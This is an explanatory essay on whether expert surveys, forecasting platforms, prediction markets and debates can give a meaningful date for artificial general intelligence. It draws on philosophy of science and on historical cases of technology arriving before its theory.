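# Can expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and debates tell us when artificial general intelligence will arrive?

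## What are people asked when they are asked for a date?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Current AI systems outperform specialists at some of that work but are unreliable at other parts, and governments, investors and AI companies want to know when the remaining gap will close. There is no agreed way to measure the gap, so people who want a date ask researchers who publish on AI, forecasters with good records on other subjects, traders in prediction markets, and speakers or essayists who argue a case in public.

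Critics of this practice hold that nobody can date AGI without a scientific theory of what intelligence is and how to produce it, so pooling opinions only combines guesses. Defenders answer that pooled judgement still provides weak evidence, and that people have to make decisions before such a theory exists. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They warn against treating the answers as a reliable guide to the truth, but defend them as "one important piece of the puzzle". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, concede that resolving some disputes about AGI may require a conceptual breakthrough. They add that defence planners routinely prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on how likely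 those are.

### The event behind the date

A date for AGI is meaningful only if the person giving it has settled on an event, and people use "AGI" for many different events. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people largely agreed on what the model could do but disputed whether those abilities counted as general intelligence. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, later suggested that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI, citing coding ability on a par with the company's own top engineers.

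Survey designers write their own definitions. The best-known survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts sends to people who publish at leading AI conferences. It uses two definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when machines working without human help can do "every task better and more cheaply" than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when the same is true of every occupation. For both, Grace and colleagues tell respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider whether the machines are feasible, not whether anyone adopts them.

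Respondents in 2023 placed FAOL about seventy years after HLMI, although the two events look nearly identical, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Even professional readers confuse the definitions. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which respondents are told to leave out.

The initials HLMI also have more than one definition. ESPAI has kept its wording since its first round in 2016, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). A separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used the initials for "human-level machine intelligence" and defined it less demandingly, as machines doing most paid tasks better than the median worker. Anyone who compares dates from the two surveys to see how opinion has changed is partly measuring the difference in definition.

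More recent definitions restrict what counts as AGI in other ways. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys experts, the public and superforecasters (people with top accuracy records in earlier forecasting tournaments). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports its spring 2026 round, which restricted AGI to non-physical work and required that the system be on sale. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the economy altogether. It scores AI systems on ten equally weighted broad abilities from a standard psychological model of human cognition, including reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage, using tasks adapted from those that psychologists give to people. A score of 100% is AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing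 new long-term memories. The score does not directly predict automation, as the paper acknowledges, so a system could reach 100% while FAOL was still far off.

| Term | Work covered | Human standard | Cost condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| FAOL, Grace and colleagues | Every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
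| HLMI, *Forecasting AI Progress* | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Median person paid for the task in 2019 | None |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance | At most five times the cost of human labour |
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities | Well-educated adult | None |

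Some forecasts that circulate as AGI dates are for a different milestone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI. A company might reach that point some time before machines could do every task, let alone every job.

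The date also depends on which event is being forecast. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

### Four ways of collecting judgement

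For each milestone, ESPAI's respondents give three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them receive the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and fill in the years, and the other half receive the years and fill in the probabilities. The survey counts careless and careful replies equally and has no penalty for being wrong. Surveys do reach thousands of people who know AI research and might never join a forecasting site, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that these respondents may lack general forecasting skill.

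Forecasting tournaments and platforms ask participants for probabilities, then score and rank them on accuracy once the outcomes are known. Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, runs such questions continuously and combines the answers into a community forecast. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, experts and superforecasters also debated their forecasts and then revised them.

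A forecast can be scored only if someone can eventually settle the question, and this requirement changes what people are asked to predict. Metaculus defines AGI by four testable conditions. Sarma and colleagues argue that such concrete criteria set a lower bar than most broad ideas of AGI and so lead to earlier dates. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours is less sure whether the definition makes the dates too early or too late. Its *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes the definition as both too strict, because it requires general robotic skill, and too lax, because it omits long projects and original scientific insight.

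In a prediction market, traders try to profit by buying and selling contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract paying one dollar trades at 30 cents, the price implies a chance of about 30%, and a trader who thinks the true chance is higher can expect to gain by buying. This works well when the contract pays out soon. A contract on AGI by 2050 may lock up a trader's money for decades, so even someone confident that the price is wrong can have better uses for the cash. Sarma and colleagues also worry that in a thinly traded market, a participant with a large stake in an AI company could gain more by moving the price, and so influencing public expectations about timelines, than by winning the bet.

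Debates and essay contests reward persuasion, because the audience votes or the judges award a prize before anyone knows who was right. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI, announced plans to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Such a contest can bring out reasons that a probability alone doesn't show. It can also favour vivid entries over likely ones, since the details that make a story more convincing also make it less likely to come true in full.

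### Why a median of 2050 is not a prediction of 2050

A forecaster who accounts for uncertainty spreads probability over many years. This probability distribution gives, for each year, the chance that the event will have happened by then. The median is the year when that chance reaches 50%. The lower and upper quartiles are the years when it reaches 25% and 75%, so half of the probability lies between them.

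In LEAP's spring 2026 round, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If this happens, the experts' distribution for the date has its lower quartile at 2039, its median at 2050 and its upper quartile at 2065. That distribution gives AGI about a 2% chance of arriving in 2050 itself and a 25% chance of arriving after 2065, so "experts expect AGI in 2050" would be a misleading summary.

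Those figures also leave out the forecasts of no AGI this century. If a single forecaster held the views above, including a 20% chance of no AGI before 2100, multiplying each figure by 0.8 would give a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. That forecaster's overall median would be in the late 2050s, not 2050.

The most likely single year can also differ from the median. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published their scenario, their most likely year was 2027, while their medians were somewhat later. In November 2025 they added a note to the page to prevent misunderstanding. Such a gap is normal because the event cannot happen before today but might be a century away, and the small chance of very late dates makes the median later than the most likely year.

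To produce a published survey curve, Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three points and then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that respondents never see the curve drawn for them, and that a gamma distribution usually cannot pass through all three points because it has only two adjustable parameters. The choice of curve has little effect on the combined result. Averaging is more misleading because it can hide disagreement. If one respondent gives 10% by 2050 and another gives 90%, the average is 50%, which neither of them believes.

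For this reason Adamczewski prefers to report two points on the curve and the spread of individual answers, and advises against reporting the median year alone. In a reanalysis that merges HLMI and FAOL, the median expert gives a 20% chance by 2048. A quarter of the experts put that chance below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

### Scoring a forecast

A single outcome rarely proves a probability wrong. Someone who gives rain a 30% chance has not made a mistake if it rains. Judging a forecaster's probabilities takes many forecasts. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

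Calibration alone is a low standard. A forecaster who knows that it rains on 30% of days can say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated without ever telling a wet day from a dry one. The Brier score also gives credit for telling them apart. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

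Lower scores are better. Suppose two people forecast whether an AI system will pass a certain test by the end of the year. One gives 10%, the other gives 40%, and the system passes. The 10% forecast scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and the 40% forecast scores (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36, so the second forecaster did better. If the system had failed, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.16, and the first forecaster would have done better. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

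Squaring the gap means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 40% and says so has an expected score of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. If the same person says 10% to sound sceptical, the expected score worsens to 0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.33. For any belief *q* and stated probability *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Debates don't give speakers the same incentive to be honest, since a speaker may well win more votes by sounding surer than the evidence allows.

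All of this needs many questions with known answers. AGI is a single event that has not happened under any definition in the table, so nobody has a track record in predicting it, as Sarma and colleagues observe. Dates that have already passed help only a little. Someone who gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 scores 0.0001 on that question, and someone who gave it 5% scores 0.0025. Both scores are close to perfect, but the two forecasters may disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Even its arrival would not clearly show who forecasts well, because one event is a very small sample and people may dispute whether it has occurred. LEAP's organisers avoid that dispute by letting a majority of the panel decide, but this makes each answer partly a forecast of other panellists' opinions.

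Researchers are left with indirect evidence, such as how the same groups did on AI questions that have since resolved, whether their answers change when a question is reworded, and whether debate makes them more accurate on questions with known answers. Applying any of these results to the date of AGI requires assuming that skill on near, well-defined questions extends to a distant, vague one. Sarma and colleagues warn that a person may be well calibrated about next year's test scores but badly calibrated about general intelligence. They also find no empirical basis for deciding whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting should count for more.

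## Why might opinion be no substitute for a theory of intelligence?

The missing track record is a problem that time could partly cure, as more forecasts about AI come due. Some critics of AGI surveys have a more basic objection. They think that nobody who answers such a survey knows enough about intelligence for the answer to carry information about a date, however well the organisers word the questions. Their case rests on three premises:

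1. AGI depends on scientific discoveries that nobody has made yet.
2. Nobody can date a discovery whose content is unknown.
3. Polling people, or having them argue, adds no knowledge that none of them has.

If all three are true, the median answer of thousands of researchers describes their opinions but gives no information about AGI. The case fails if any of them is false. If AGI needs only larger versions of existing systems, its date depends on money, chips and electricity, which people can forecast to some extent. If researchers can sense that a discovery is close, a survey can collect what they sense. The claim about polling is almost trivially true when nobody knows anything relevant, but doubtful when many people each know a little.

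Later sections examine whether AGI needs new discoveries and whether polling and debate add anything. The claim about dating AGI's arrival must come first because it is meant to hold whatever the survey results.

### Popper and Deutsch on future knowledge

The philosopher of science Karl Popper made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By "historicism" he meant the view that scientific laws allow people to predict the course of history, and Marxism was a main target. He argued, as Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* explains, that the growth of human knowledge influences history and that nobody can predict this growth by rational methods, so nobody can predict the course of history.

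Popper found the claim that we cannot predict future knowledge convincing in itself. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his reason: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could fully describe a future discovery would already have made it.

In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing, said that someone forecasting the next century's energy supply in 1900 would have left out nuclear power. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew that it could be a source of energy. Even if the forecaster had somehow learned that nuclear power was coming, they might have wrongly concluded that fossil fuels would fade and that carbon dioxide would not build up in the atmosphere. Nobody in 1900 could have known that an environmental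 movement would turn people against nuclear power.

Deutsch accepts predictions that follow from a good explanation but rejects prophecy, which claims to know things that depend on knowledge nobody has yet. Astronomers can predict the orbit of Mars because they can explain it, and because human affairs would have to change drastically before anyone moved the planet. Even this prediction is a conjecture that could be wrong, though its rivals have failed under criticism.

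Deutsch holds himself to the same rule. Walker pointed to a passage in Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* about people becoming immortal within the next few lifetimes. Deutsch could not recall the wording, but said that if he had written that people would solve the problem within a certain number of years, it was a prophecy and he should not have written it. He defended only the negative claim that no known law of nature limits the human lifespan. A predicted date for AGI is also a claim that people will solve a problem within a certain number of years.

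Deutsch also rejects probabilistic forecasts of events that new knowledge will significantly affect. The blog noah's notes quotes a sentence from the same book in which he denies that a good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" in such cases. By that standard, a survey respondent who gives AGI a 50% chance by some year has no better grounds than one who just names the year. Deutsch accepts probabilities in cases like asteroids from the asteroid belt, where the probability comes from a good explanation of how the objects move.

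### Bouchard's case against AGI surveys

Yarrow Bouchard, a Canadian writer, has applied this reasoning to AGI in posts and comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum serves a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members take near-term AGI seriously. Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, lists six problems that she thinks researchers must solve first:

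- **Hierarchical planning.** Making a sandwich includes fetching bread, which includes walking to the kitchen, which may include stepping over the cat. An AI system has to plan at all of these levels.
- **Continual learning.** People go on learning all their lives, while an AI model normally stops when its training ends.
- **Learning from video.** Text comes in words, which are convenient units to predict. A single pixel means nothing by itself.
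- **Data efficiency.** People often learn from a few examples. AlphaStar, a system that the AI company DeepMind built to play the video game StarCraft II, started from 971,000 recorded human games. At ten minutes each, that is about 18 years of continuous play. It then trained against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years.
- **Generalisation.** A system has to cope with situations unlike those in its training data.
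- **Reliability.** Some jobs require a success rate of 99.999%, and a system that is right 90% of the time may be of little use in them.

Bouchard says that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have made no progress on any of the six. This is the claim in the post most open to challenge, but her point about dates would hold even if only one necessary discovery remained that nobody knows how to make.

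Bouchard also argues that past progress gives no usable trend. People who feel that AI in general has advanced quickly can extrapolate from that and expect AGI soon, while someone who sees hardly any progress on the six problems can conclude that they will take centuries. Citing Deutsch, she rejects both conclusions because neither explains why the trend exists or why it should continue. She thinks AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years of her post. Beyond that, she considers it impossible to say whether it is 30, 60, 90 or 120 years away.

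In a 2025 forum comment, Bouchard tried using a random number generator to answer a poll on the median year for AGI. It gave 133 years (2158), then 58 years (2083). She could find no reason to think that her own judgement would do better, and asked for evidence that anyone had ever accurately predicted when scientists would solve a basic research problem.

She argues that the arrival date depends on which theory of intelligence is correct. If human-like intelligence only requires making today's neural networks a thousand times larger, AGI could be close. If it requires the detailed wiring of the human brain, AGI is probably distant, because neuroscientists don't yet have the tools to map that wiring. She notes that the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and François Chollet and the neuroscience writer Jeff Hawkins are each confident of a route to AGI, but the four routes rest on completely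 different ideas. Averaging their dates would combine predictions from four theories, at least three of which may be wrong.

Bouchard does see some use for surveys. She thinks people who rely on others' guesses anyway should at least know what a broad range of experts guess, because predictions of an early arrival make better stories and spread more widely. But she says she would learn more from long, open-ended interviews, because experts' reasons interest her more than their numbers. She has also criticised the wording of one LEAP question. Her view had not softened by May 2026, when she compared current research on AGI safety to paying philosophers in the 1920s to prevent social media addiction, before anyone had built a proper computer.

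### What could justify a probability?

Popper and Deutsch argue from the nature of knowledge, while the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar distrust of forecasts by asking what evidence could support them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they examine estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, which some people cite in policy debates. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic.

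One basis for a forecast is induction from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, called the reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. Extinction caused by AI has no comparable cases. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

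Another basis for a probability estimate is deduction from a trusted model. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate it with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a thief searches for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Holmes can give the exact odds of catching the thief because he understands everything about the search except which bust holds the jewel. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by combining a physical model with records of thousands of small impacts. No such model exists for the future of AI technology and its governance.

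The last is subjective judgement, where the forecaster gives no derivation and relies on a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor object that skill at one kind of question may not extend to another. If a brilliant forecaster of elections announced that aliens would land within a year, the election record would be no reason to believe it. They add that a record cannot show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. The other is better, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to show this reliably with Brier scores.

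Some of this also applies to AGI dates, including the doubt about transferring skill. The objection to deduction applies almost unchanged. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention attempts to estimate the computing power AGI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain, and they consider the assumptions much weaker than those behind asteroid estimates.

The objection to induction is weaker for AGI than for human extinction. Extinction has never happened, but people have invented many things, so a forecaster of AGI has past cases to consult, even if they are poor matches. The point about tiny risks applies to anyone who gives AGI a very small probability, such as a sceptic who puts it at one in a thousand, but not to a forecaster who gives it a 40% chance by 2050.

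Narayanan and Kapoor object less to forecasts of AI milestones. They consider forecasts of test scores or economic effects more achievable, and they accept that success on some milestones is evidence of skill on others. Their complaint about AGI forecasts is about how AGI is defined. They cite a Metaculus question on whether machines will reach parity with human intelligence before 2040, which more than 1,300 forecasters had collectively given a 96% chance. They agreed with that figure, but the question counted success on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science as parity, and they thought that too weak a test to matter for policy. They also write that they have no objection in principle to probabilities for unique events, and that better evidence could in theory change their minds about AI risk, whereas Popper's argument, if it works, would rule out such evidence.

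*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, argues that people make forecasts whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", but readers will differ widely over what "negligible" means. Numbers at least show how far two people disagree and how much each changes their forecast when something happens. Hickman's example is the Metaculus forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. While published commentary was divided, the forecast stood at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 45% in late January 2022, then rose to 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

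The example shows that a crowd can make useful forecasts without an obvious reference class, but it is a much weaker defence of predicted dates for AGI. The forecasters were judging a familiar kind of event a few weeks away, with news of the crisis arriving daily. Hickman's point about clarity also holds for AGI, but it concerns communication, and two people can state exactly how they disagree while both are guessing.

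### A field without a shared paradigm

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described an early, pre-paradigmatic stage of a science, in which researchers don't yet agree on which questions matter, what counts as evidence or how to interpret what they observe. Sarma and colleagues find signs of this stage in the disputes over AGI forecasts, particularly those about whether larger models will be enough or AI needs new designs, and about what intelligence is. If they are right, more data may not settle these disputes, because each side will interpret it in its own way.

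A small example comes from LEAP, where a panellist based a forecast of moderate progress by 2030 on the time horizon published by the research organisation METR, which measures how long a software task AI systems can complete. The panellist reasoned that if the trend continued, AI would be doing tasks that take people weeks or months. Bouchard replied that the same graph is no evidence of anything significant about AGI. Neither disputed the data points, but they disagreed about whether success on those tasks has anything to do with general intelligence, and more data points would not settle that.

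Uneven ability makes the evidence harder to interpret. Sarma and colleagues consider a system that exceeds people in 80% of domains. It may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains. An accepted theory of intelligence would let researchers say whether the remaining abilities were minor extensions of what the system already did or required something different in kind, but without one, people rely on their prior beliefs.

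"Pre-paradigmatic" describes some parts of the field better than others, however. Researchers who train neural networks share methods, tests and well-established regularities in how performance improves with computing power. They work much as Kuhn thought scientists with a paradigm do, solving one recognised problem after another. But they do not agree on how their results relate to general intelligence, so a researcher could know a good deal about next year's systems while knowing almost nothing about how far away AGI is.

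Sarma and colleagues think forecasting can still be useful despite this objection. They suggest that forecasters track several abilities instead of one threshold. They also see value in forecasts that bring out the assumptions dividing the experts, even if the experts never converge on a date. A median year hides those assumptions. Their position is much weaker than the claim that surveys reveal when AGI will arrive.

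### Knowing when without knowing what

Popper's contradiction arises when people claim to know what a future discovery will contain, which is different from predicting its date. Mises Wire mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without understanding how to build a television set. Survey definitions of AGI similarly describe what a machine will be able to do but leave open how it will do it.

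The main criticism in Mises Wire is that Popper's argument is true only by definition. Suppose a professor tells a class that they will fail to answer some exam questions, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The reason is correct, but the students may still know every answer on the exam. Similarly, if "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then nobody has it now. That leaves open how much people can correctly predict about later science. The article accepts that unforeseen discoveries will very probably shape history, but denies that logic alone can prove this.

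Holmes's thief shows how somebody can estimate when he will find an answer without knowing what it is. Suppose he breaks one bust a night. He does not know which of the six holds the jewel, but his chance of finding it by the fourth night is four in six, or two-thirds. He can work this out because he knows how many places there are to search and how fast he is searching.

Now suppose that he does not know the number of busts, and thinks it equally likely that there are 6 or 600. His chance of finding the jewel within six nights is:

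0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (6/600) ≈ 50%

An accomplice who gives the smaller number only a 10% chance gets a very different answer:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (6/600) ≈ 11%

The two have seen the same evidence and disagree only about how many busts there are to search. New evidence can still change their minds. After five nights without finding the jewel, the thief should lower his probability that there are only six busts from 50% to about 14%, because five failures in a row are unlikely with six busts but almost certain with 600.

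AGI forecasters are in a worse position than either thief. They know something about the speed of the search, such as how quickly companies can run experiments and how much they are spending, but very little about how many approaches there are to try. Bouchard has suggested that the number of possible theories of the mind could be astronomically large or even infinite. If every theory were equally likely, no amount of searching would give useful odds, but researchers follow up approaches that have partly worked rather than choosing at random.

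Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, has estimated when breakthroughs will arrive without knowing what they will be. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that there was perhaps a 30% or 40% chance that the current approach to AI would stall within a few years. Even then, he saw a strong chance that researchers would overcome the obstacles by about 2030 to 2035, because of the enormous sums going into the research and his impression that changes of the necessary size happen several times a decade. Bouchard asked why the breakthroughs should not come in 2070 or 2130 instead.

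Kokotajlo's argument does what Popper argued nobody can do, but imprecisely, because the result depends on which past advances count as changes of the right size. Such changes are frequent if the rise of language models counts, but there are no past examples if the right comparison is a first correct theory of intelligence. Bouchard's question exposes that weakness, but it doesn't show that AGI is as likely to arrive in 2130 as in 2033. Other things being equal, more money and more researchers should bring a discovery forward, so someone who knows about these resources knows a little about when it will come.

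People close to a result often know something about when it will arrive. A research team with a working prototype and a short list of faults can estimate the remaining work, although it may be badly wrong. The physicists of 1900 had no prototype of a nuclear reactor and no such list. Timing seems to become harder to estimate as the number of unknown steps grows. Bouchard accepts a version of this when she calls AGI very unlikely within five to ten years and says that only the later years are too unclear to forecast.

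Even Deutsch has praised a dated forecast. He told Walker about a 1970s book, *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, which expected the country to collapse at around that time. Critics vilified the book. Deutsch remembers its author being only five years out, though the Soviet Union formally dissolved in 1991, seven years after 1984. He considers the forecast legitimate because it rested on an explanation of why the Soviet system could not last. One success, remembered after the event, is little evidence that such forecasts usually work, but the example does show that Deutsch objects to dates given without explanations. Some survey respondents presumably have explanations, but the years and probabilities that ESPAI collects don't show which respondents have them and which are guessing.

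The claim that nobody can predict when an unknown discovery will be made is therefore too strong, but predictions do become less informative as the missing knowledge grows. To show that AGI surveys contain no information, critics would have to show that AGI is still many unknown discoveries away, which is what they and their opponents disagree about.

### The same doubt applies to late dates

If nobody can know when the missing discoveries will come, nobody can rule out that they will come soon. In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, Aryeh Englander similarly asked whether uncertainty "cuts both ways", since they call forecasts of AI risk unreliable but are confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

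Bouchard faces the same difficulty. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), she put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand. She later put the chance of AGI within the next decade at much less than one in ten thousand. A professional forecaster who debated her on the forum objected that someone who thinks technology is unpredictable five years ahead should not be extremely confident that AGI is further away than that.

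She has called her own estimate as unrigorous as anyone else's, and written that such guesses, including hers, have very little meaning or value. She says she gave a figure only because people on the forum would not otherwise include her in the discussion, and that she would prefer to talk about the technical problems. This is a fair answer to the charge of false precision, but it does not explain why the figure should be 0.1% rather than 5%. The difference matters to anyone who takes her doubts as a reason to disregard near-term AGI.

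Her list of six problems could explain it, if solving all of them in time is much harder than solving one. Suppose that researchers have a 32% chance of solving each problem by the end of 2032. If success on one has no bearing on the others, their chance of solving all six is 0.32⁶, or about 0.1%. But the problems look related. A method that allowed systems to learn from a few examples might also help them with unfamiliar situations. If a single advance solved all six, the chance would be 32%. To choose between those figures, Bouchard would need to know how the problems are connected, which is part of the theory of intelligence that she says nobody has. She has proposed a survey that would ask researchers for the odds on each problem before asking about all of them together, which might show how connected they think the problems are.

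Bouchard also uses history to support her low estimate. She argues that a science usually takes a long time to get from its pre-paradigmatic stage to the point where engineers have mastered the technology built on it, and she knows of no case in which this took only seven years. Deutsch rejects this kind of inference from past cases, and Narayanan and Kapoor would accept it only with a suitable reference class. Her argument also assumes that the science has to come before the technology.

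## Can a technology be dated, or built, before its science is understood?

Engineers have built some machines before anyone could explain how they worked, but could build others only after a scientific discovery. The critics assume that AGI depends on undiscovered science, which would put it in the second group. The usual examples in this argument are steam engines, aeroplanes and nuclear reactors, and they do not all support the same side.

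### Steam, flight and nuclear power

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder as a piston rose, a spray of cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston back down. Physicists had no clear account of the thermodynamics until around 1860, almost 150 years later. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, cite steam power as a technology that came before its theory and helped to prompt it. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) adds that James Watt improved the engine before there was a mature theory of heat.

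Newcomen did need some science, though. According to the Linda Hall Library, he essentially combined Thomas Savery's steam vacuum pump with Denis Papin's atmospheric piston. Both devices used air pressure, which Torricelli, Pascal and others had investigated in the seventeenth century. Someone who knew nothing of air pressure would have had little reason to condense steam under a piston. The engine therefore had to come after one advance in physics but not another, and before it worked, an observer could easily have misjudged which advance was essential.

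Flight is a similar case. Simon and colleagues describe how people built aeroplanes by trial and error, with some inspiration from nature, and how these aeroplanes helped to motivate the aerodynamic theory that later improved aircraft and explained how birds fly. The Wright brothers had no theory that could reliably predict a wing's lift from its shape, so in 1901 they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of about 200 small model wings. They made their first powered flight in 1903.

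The Wright brothers were no better than anyone else at predicting when they would succeed. Wilbur recalled in a 1908 speech that in 1901, two years before their first powered flight, he had told Orville that people would not fly for fifty years.

Nuclear power fits the critics' premise much better. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a way to release that power. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron released two, those two could act on other nuclei, and the reaction would sustain itself. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 but did not know which element, if any, would do this. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that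 neutrons split uranium, and a team in Chicago started the first reactor four years later.

Trial and error probably could not have produced a reactor before physicists knew about neutrons and fission. But the case is also a reason to doubt confident claims that AGI is far off, because the leading expert in the field dismissed nuclear power nine years before a reactor worked. Szilard did better because he could describe the missing discovery, although even he could not know when someone would make it. Once Hahn and Strassmann had made it, most of the remaining work was engineering, and it became much easier to judge when a reactor would work.

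The premise that technology has to wait for science is thus roughly true of reactors and largely false of steam engines and aeroplanes. If a machine can be built before its theory is understood, the lack of a theory of intelligence is no reason to rule out AGI soon. But this gives defenders of AGI surveys only limited support, because it doesn't show that anyone can predict the year AGI will arrive. Wilbur Wright could not predict the year of powered flight in 1901.

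### Machines that never worked

All three examples are of machines that eventually worked, which is why people remember them. Alchemists also worked by trial and error without a sound theory, and spent centuries trying to turn cheap metals into gold. They failed because no chemical reaction can turn one element into another. Physicists, by contrast, have understood since the 1930s how fusion powers the sun, but no power station yet sells electricity from fusion. If the list included such cases, practical work would look much less likely to succeed on any particular schedule, with or without a theory.

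Tom Davidson had to deal with this bias in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He listed 11 major advances that serious scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. Taken at face value, such a record might suggest that a field has a 50% chance of reaching a central goal within 50 years of starting. Davidson acknowledged the selection bias in a list of successes and also gave a more conservative reading, a 25% chance within 100 years.

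Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse by listing only problems that went unsolved for centuries. A fair sample would need a record of what people were trying to build at some past date, including projects now forgotten.

### Deep learning without an explanation

Deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, repeatedly adjusts the numerical weights of a large neural network so that the network does better on its training data. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight at every step. Researchers still have no unified explanation of why deep learning works so well. Most training methods came from trial and error, and Simon and colleagues think the mysteries are arguably deeper now than one or two decades ago.

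Some critics have called the field "alchemy" because its explanations have fallen behind its methods. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests why this happened. Methods that scale well tend to keep improving when researchers give them more data and computing power, and these improvements have become fairly predictable. Looking for a good explanation is separate work with less certain results, and a team that only wants a better system can often do without one.

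In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured the unpredictability of language by how well someone could guess the next letter of a text. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* points out that no theory in the following seventy years predicted that a machine trained to guess the next piece of text would learn to reason and hold a conversation. It concludes that practice "necessarily precedes theory" in complex systems of this kind. One example cannot show that practice must always come first, and Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of deep learning is already emerging. Their evidence includes simplified networks for which mathematicians can work out exactly how learning proceeds, and simple laws relating a model's size and data to its performance.

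Even a complete theory of this kind might not resolve the critics' objections. It would explain how networks learn and perhaps predict how well a larger one will perform, but it might not define general intelligence or measure how far a network is from it. Building AGI could require a theory of learning, a theory of intelligence, both or neither.

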